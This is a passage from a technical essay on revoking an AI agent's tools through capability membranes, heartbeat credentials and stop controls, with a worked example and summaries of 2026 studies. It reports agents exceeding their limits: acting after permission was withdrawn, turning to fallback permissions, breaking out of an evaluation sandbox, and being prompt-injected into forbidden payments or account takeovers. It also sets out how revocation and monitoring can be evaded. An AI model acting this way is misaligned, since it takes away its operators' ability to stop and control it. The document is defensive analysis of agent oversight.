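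Terminating a worker does more damage when several guests share it. In the daemon's early design, each guest gets its own worker by default, so a guest that loops forever harms only itself. But the user may also put several guests in one worker. If one of them holds a revoked capability, terminating the worker ends them all, including those that never had anything to do with the capability, and they lose whatever they had only in memory. The same design sets no limit on how much memory a worker can use, so a hostile guest could in principle exhaust the memory of the machine, which also runs the daemon responsible for revocation.

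### What the demonstration tests

The steps Shreves describes only add to what the agent holds. The demonstration is therefore evidence that an agent can do useful work with a few narrow grants, which many people who deploy agents would doubt, but it provides no evidence about revocation.

Shreves also writes as a supporter of the architecture. He says that it "is not theoretical" and that it works, and he calls object-capability confinement "battle-tested at scale". The general approach has run in production for years, but that claim doesn't carry over to a new prototype. He reports no measurements and no attempt by an outsider to break out of the Familiar or to keep access after losing it. That is a serious gap for a boundary in JavaScript, since people quickly found holes in the Realms shim once Figma relied on it.

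Shreves's main example is a theft of Instagram accounts at the end of May 2026. The attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to somebody else's account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address, and the attackers gave the assistant the code and received a link to reset the password. Shreves argues that under a capability design the assistant would never have held the power to add an address, so the attack would have failed at the first request.

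That is right about an assistant whose job doesn't include changing addresses. But people do lose access to their old email, and a company may want its assistant to help them. That assistant must have some form of the power to change addresses, and confinement doesn't establish whether the person asking owns the account. Shreves's design handles this by building an identity check into the capability, and that check, rather than confinement, would stop the thief. The attackers said their method failed on every account that used multi-factor authentication, even by text message, which the assistant couldn't waive. Shreves is right that a confined agent can't be manipulated into doing things it was never given the power to do, but someone may still talk it into misusing the powers it has, and in that case an owner would want to revoke them quickly.

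A test of that would take the remote directory away while the agent is halfway through summarising it. By then the agent should have run its own code on the directory, passed one file to a second guest and stored the directory under two names. The tester would delete one name, then all of them, and after each step try every reference anyone had obtained.

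## A membrane around an AI agent's tools: what one revocation stops

Suppose that Bob is an AI agent and Alice operates him. He works through five tools, for mail, files, scheduling, running code and starting other agents. Alice puts all five behind one membrane, using the small JavaScript version:

    const tools = { mail, files, schedule, code, agents };
    const { wrapper: toolsW, revoke } = makeMembrane(tools);
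    startAgent(toolsW);

Bob does six things before Alice changes her mind:

    const budget = toolsW.files.open("budget.txt");
    ted.use(budget);
    const nina = toolsW.agents.start("Tidy the archive");
    const link = toolsW.files.shareLink("plan.pdf");
    toolsW.schedule.at("Monday 09:00", "Mail the budget to the board");
    toolsW.mail.send(thousandAddresses, newsletter);

    revoke();                                        // Alice

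Ted is a helper that Bob runs in his own process. Nina is a helper that the `agents` tool starts for him on Alice's side. `link` is a web address where anyone can download the plan.

The outcomes below are reasoning from the pattern, not the results of an experiment, and they assume that the membrane's code has no faults.

| What Bob did | After the revocation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the budget | Stops | `budget` is a wrapper |
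| Shared it with Ted | Stops | Ted has the same wrapper |
| Started Nina | She continues | She has direct references on Alice's side |
| Received a link | Still works | It is text |
| Scheduled a job | Depends on the scheduler | The scheduler may run it with its own access |
| Began sending a mail | Depends on the mail tool | The tool has already accepted the order |

The first two items stop as they did in the earlier examples, though Bob and Ted keep whatever they have already read.

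Nina keeps her access to the archive after the revocation because code on Alice's side created her and gave her direct references to the files. Bob's reference to Nina is a wrapper, so the revocation cuts him off from her. She carries on with her last instructions, and he can no longer tell her to stop. If he had passed her `budget`, the membrane would have unwrapped it on its way back to Alice's side, and Nina would now have the real file. The `code` tool raises the same problem, because a program that Bob submitted as text runs on Alice's side with whatever access the tool gives it, and a loop in that program keeps running after the revocation.

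In the mailing-list thread *Delegation technologies*, Karp warns that an owner who doesn't also revoke everything further down the chain is "vulnerable to sock puppets". Nina could be Bob's sock puppet. If he told her before the revocation to mail the files to an outside address, she can still do it.

The link passes through the membrane as data, and the file server accepts it from anyone, much as Tahoe-LAFS does with its access strings. Bob needs some way to fetch the file, but he may already have sent the link to somebody else.

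Whether the job runs on Monday depends on what the scheduler stored. Bob could have scheduled it in either of these ways:

    toolsW.schedule.at("Monday 09:00", => toolsW.mail.send(board, budget));
    toolsW.schedule.at("Monday 09:00", "Mail the budget to the board");

With the first line, the scheduler holds a wrapper for Bob's function, calls it on Monday and gets an error. With the second, the scheduler holds a sentence, which it gives to a new agent that has its own access to the mail and the files. That agent was never behind Bob's membrane, so revocation doesn't stop it from sending the budget.

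The mail tool finishes what it has accepted, as Carol did with her newsletter order, so all thousand messages go out. But if `newsletter` is an object on Bob's side, and the tool calls it to get the text for each recipient, the revocation makes the next such call fail. The mailing may then stop partway, for example after 412 messages, and Bob can't find out which ones went out.

### Names in the text and references in the program

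The model inside Bob can't hold a reference, because it only takes in and produces text. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that a language model calls a tool indirectly, by producing structured text that names the tool and its arguments. An ordinary program, the interpreter, reads that text, makes the call and adds the answer to the model's next input.

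The interpreter therefore has to match names to references:

    const handles = new Map();
    handles.set("file-1", toolsW.files.open("budget.txt"));

The model receives only the name `file-1`. When it outputs a request to read `file-1`, the interpreter looks up the name and calls the wrapper. After the revocation, the name is still in the conversation and the model may keep using it, but the wrapper has been revoked, so the call fails. The model also can't give Ted access by writing `file-1` in a message, unless the interpreter puts the wrapper in Ted's table.

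A small change to the interpreter would undo this protection. Suppose it stores the path "budget.txt" and opens the file itself, using the rights any program has on Alice's machine. Every request then bypasses the membrane, and her revocation has no effect. The model's text could look the same in both designs.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that separates names from access in this way. In his main example, an agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. PORTICO gives it temporary handles for the second file and withdraws them once the tests pass, although the file's name stays in the conversation. He compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a handle afterwards, while the other system allowed all ten. This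 confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often agents try to reuse old access. His test system handled one request at a time. With concurrent requests, he notes, the monitor must check the handle again immediately before the effect, to close the gap that the model checkers found in the caretaker.

Disabling the wrapper around a tool blocks calls through it whatever the model writes. *RAMPART* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that instead deletes the tool's description from the next prompt, after which, according to the paper, the agent "simply cannot produce the call". This may be a good way to stop a model from choosing a tool. But if the interpreter still has the tool, it will run any request with the right name, and the model could pick up that name from a web page or its own notes.

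### Keeping keys out of the text

Many tools need a password or an API key. If the mail tool keeps its key on Alice's side of the membrane, Bob can send mail without seeing the key, and Alice can revoke his access. If he ever reads the key, the membrane can't take it back, because the key is data. The Endo Familiar hides locators from agents for this reason.

Keys often sit in ordinary files, where an agent can spread them by accident. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, so the agent publishes the key too. Adam and colleagues found that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Neither request is suspicious, and both tools work as they should. Revoking the agent's tools afterwards wouldn't make the key private again, so the user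 would have to replace it.

Text can also influence other agents after its owner has withdrawn it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested memory systems that still returned a revoked policy. The agents had decoy tools that recorded each call but had no real effects. In 62 runs, the first agent acted unsafely on the old policy and wrote its decision in a journal. A second agent then read the journal and was asked an ordinary question. It repeated the unsafe action in 42 of those runs. Filtering what the second agent retrieved reduced this to 13. If Bob leaves notes where Nina can read them, he may still influence what she does with her access.

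*ClawMMU* (2026) offers a way to invalidate information derived from stored memory. Each page of memory has a counter that goes up when the owner revokes or corrects the page. When an agent derives something from the page, such as a summary, the system stores the counter's current value with it. Whenever an agent uses the summary, the system checks the stored value against the page's counter and treats the summary as invalid if the stored value is lower. The system doesn't have to find every copy, and restoring an old checkpoint doesn't restore the old counters, so a revoked summary stays invalid. This works only inside the memory system, so it can't affect a summary that Bob has mailed to someone.

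### When the tool trusts the text

Bob can also do harm while his access is valid. A membrane passes text arguments through unchanged, so a `pay` tool behind it receives whatever account number the model wrote. If a malicious web page led the model to write a thief's account number, the tool pays the thief. The FORTRAN compiler failed in the same way when it accepted the name of the billing file.

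For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read specific versions of the public code for three sets of agent-building software: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. The paper examines whether the software checks the values in a model's tool call against a policy before the tool runs. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has. None checks the values by default, although developers can add such checks.

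He then gave LangChain a scripted request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran it on a mock payment system. His own program, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

The audit relies partly on a companion test of how often models make such requests. When hidden instructions presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task, twelve cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, and fifteen flagship models 19%, all in a sandbox. ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that had 40 rounds to find a way past it. In a separate test, it let through all ten legitimate requests. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the attacks and the defence, so these results are weak evidence of how ScopeGate would perform against a determined outsider. He also reports that an early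 version accepted "not a number" as a payment amount. The finding about the defaults is stronger, because anyone can check it by reading the code.

Alice could instead give Bob an object that pays only the merchant's account, which leaves no account number for an attacker to change. This works well for a short list of accounts but not for mail, where Bob may need to write to people Alice has never heard of. For mail, she needs both a check on the values and a quick way to revoke Bob's access.

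### Conditions for a complete cutoff

For one call to `revoke` to end everything Bob can do and everything he has started, all of these have to be true:

- *Bob has no other route to the world.* He has no network connection of his own, no keys, no shared global variables, and no friend with a separate membrane around the same tools.
- *The interpreter has no access of its own that the model can use.* It turns names only into references that came through the membrane.
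- *No bare reference has slipped through.* As vm2's history shows, one can be enough.
- *Bob doesn't hold the revoker, or anything that could undo it.* If the `code` tool can edit the settings that Alice's system reads on restart, he may be able to give himself a new membrane.
- *No text that he can read works as a key.*
- *Everything that Alice's side does for him depends on the same switch.* This includes Nina, the Monday job and any program he has submitted.
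- *Each tool checks the switch at the last moment before an effect becomes permanent.* Otherwise, the tool must be able to cancel the effect.
- *The order to revoke reaches the switch.*

Even specialists find it hard to guarantee the condition about other routes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation meant to isolate them. The testing organisation METR reported this the following month.

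As with a leaked reference, Alice could test a wrapper after the revocation and get the expected error while Nina was still working in the archive.

### Putting the helper behind the switch

If the `agents` tool starts Nina with `toolsW` instead of the real tools, she loses her access when Bob does. But if Bob sends her `budget`, she still receives the real file, because his messages to her cross the membrane as if they were going to Alice's side.

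Alice has to put the launcher on Bob's side of the membrane. The launcher has computing power and `toolsW`, but no direct reference to any tool. Bob and Nina can then exchange wrappers without crossing the membrane, as Bob and Ted do. But Alice's switch no longer controls the launcher. After she revokes access, Bob can still start helpers that can't reach any tools but use up processor time, so Alice also needs a way to end his process and theirs.

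If Nina's access is revoked while she is reorganizing the archive, some files may be in their new folders and the rest in the old ones. Alice can have her work on a copy and replace the original only when she has finished, but this takes extra storage, and Nina loses all her changes if the revocation comes even a minute before then.

A worker shared by several people can keep acting for one of them after that person revokes access. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two owners authorise the same remote worker. One owner's agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside service. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but the worker can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a purchase. Deleting the worker would prevent this but would also destroy the other owner's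 work. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue only after a recorded switch to permission that doesn't depend on the first owner. Each piece of work must therefore carry a record of whose permission it relies on.

### Remedies for the link and the job

The simplest remedy for the link is to return a file object instead, which the membrane wraps. But people outside the system can't open an object in their browser. If Bob needs to send links, the file server can check Alice's switch at every download, or the links can expire after a few minutes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the same two methods for access tokens. Checking each token with a central service adds a network step, a delay that the proposal accepts in most cases. Using tokens that last about five minutes also adds delay, because the agent must keep renewing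 them. An expiring link would still work for a few minutes after the revocation, and neither method recalls a plan that somebody has already downloaded.

The scheduler can store the text of Bob's request with a wrapper from his membrane, and run the job using only that wrapper. The job then fails on Monday if Alice has revoked his access. That protects her from Bob, but the board may have been expecting the budget. She needs a list of the jobs he scheduled so that she can take over the ones she still wants.

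A permission may end while a long job is running, so the tool should check it again at the last step. Santos-Grueiro tested such a check with three strong models that fixed bugs and then published the code. He withdrew their permission to publish to the production system without telling them. A service that checked only whether the target had changed accepted all twelve revoked publications, while one that also checked the permission accepted none. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

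In eleven of those twelve cases, the agents then published to a staging system, which their instructions named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use. This saved their work, but an agent that loses one permission may look for another that still works. Alice should check that she is comfortable with everything Bob's remaining permissions let him do.

Telling Bob about the revocation can help him stop cleanly. In the same study, prompt notices prevented nearly all unauthorised effects by GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma models. Without a notice, all five mostly finished the task without permission, even when they could have looked up the change. A notice therefore helps with tidying up but can't replace the switch. If Alice sends the notice before she revokes access, so that Bob can save his work, a hostile agent can use that time to copy files.

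### Holding the mail

A mail tool can keep each message in an outbox for a while and check the switch before sending it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works out how long the wait must be, in blocks, for trades on a blockchain. Each trade waits 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If Alice revokes access five blocks after the agent submits a trade, the revocation becomes final around block 25 and the trade fails. If she waits until block 50, the revocation becomes final around block 70, and the trade may go through first.

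In general, if the tool holds a message for a time *H* and a revocation takes *d* to arrive, Alice can stop the message only if she acts within

*H* − *d*

of Bob's request, which is 44 blocks in the example. The wait must be longer than the slowest revocation, not the average one. The cost is that every legitimate message goes out late by *H*, which may be acceptable for a newsletter but not for a login code.

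The tool can check for revocation once, before mailing the thousand addresses, or before each message. With a single check at the start, the whole mailing goes out or none of it does. Checking before each message lets the tool stop sooner, but some people will have received the newsletter and others won't. The tool should then keep a record on Alice's side of who received it, so that she can finish the mailing or send a correction.

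Alice might expect the stop button in her agent software to do all this. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in six frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. In each, a tool could still carry out its action after the run had been cancelled and the cancellation confirmed. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, it happened even with ordinary asynchronous code.

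Approval pauses also let actions through. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person to approve an action before it runs, but in all five, another action from the same step ran during the pause. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause ran during it, and no later actions did. Live models triggered the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that Khan had written to make it possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

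His remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve every action before the action takes effect. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. Like the membrane, SoundGate protects only against actions that pass through it.

### How many calls get through

With the switch and the tools in one process, `revoke` stops new calls at once. Agents often work across many machines, where each tool accepts a credential until it expires or the tool learns of the revocation. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the number of unauthorised operations in the meantime as

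*V* = *v* × *T*

where *v* is the number of operations per second and *T* is the remaining life of the credential. A person who clicks once a minute could do little harm in an hour. An agent that makes four calls a second could make 14,400.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a version of Rice's dead man's switch for groups of agents. A parent agent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the current time period. Its helpers must attach a recent heartbeat to every request, and the tool checks the signature and the age against its own clock. To cut off all the helpers, the operator stops the parent. No order to revoke has to reach the helpers or the tools. The longest that a helper can keep its access is

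*W* = *W*<sub>max</sub> + Δ*h* + *ε*

where *W*<sub>max</sub> is the greatest age the tool accepts, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* is the error between the clocks. With heartbeats every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30, access ends within 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2.

In a test with five helpers running on GPT-4o-mini, he stopped the parent and counted the calls that still succeeded. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the helpers made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before he ended the test. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference comes entirely from the time limit, as the formula predicts. The one-hour tokens would have worked for almost another hour, so the helpers could have made many more than 175 calls if the test had continued.

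In another test, he told a helper to ignore authentication errors and keep calling its tools. It made ten calls, and the tools refused them all. When he stopped the root of a tree of 49 agents, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds.

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, designed the scheme he tested. His headline figure, a ninetyfold improvement, compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Against a five-minute credential, which he also lists, the improvement is 7.5-fold. One three-level test took 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit of 8 seconds before allowing for clock error. The limit also depends on the parent's signing key staying secret, because a thief with the key could keep producing heartbeats. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits the scheme with revoking whole hierarchies, but only where the scheme's assumptions about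 clocks and keys hold.

Shorter age limits cut off honest agents more often. When Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats, tools refused 0.15% of legitimate requests with a maximum age of 30 seconds and 1.11% with a maximum age of 10 seconds.

A tool can also check with a central service at intervals for revocations. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured the delay with a check every five seconds. Revocation took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. At four calls a second, an agent could make about 21 calls during the longest delay. If the tool loses contact with the service, it refuses all requests once the stored result of its last check expires.

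Alice can use both a revocation switch and a time limit. When Rice suggested relying on the dead man's switch alone, Karp asked what happens if Alice wants to revoke access before the timeout. He would keep the timeout as a backup to an explicit order. In Alice's system, the membrane would stop Bob's new calls as soon as she used the revocation switch, and the heartbeat timeout would stop them within 40 seconds if her order never arrived.
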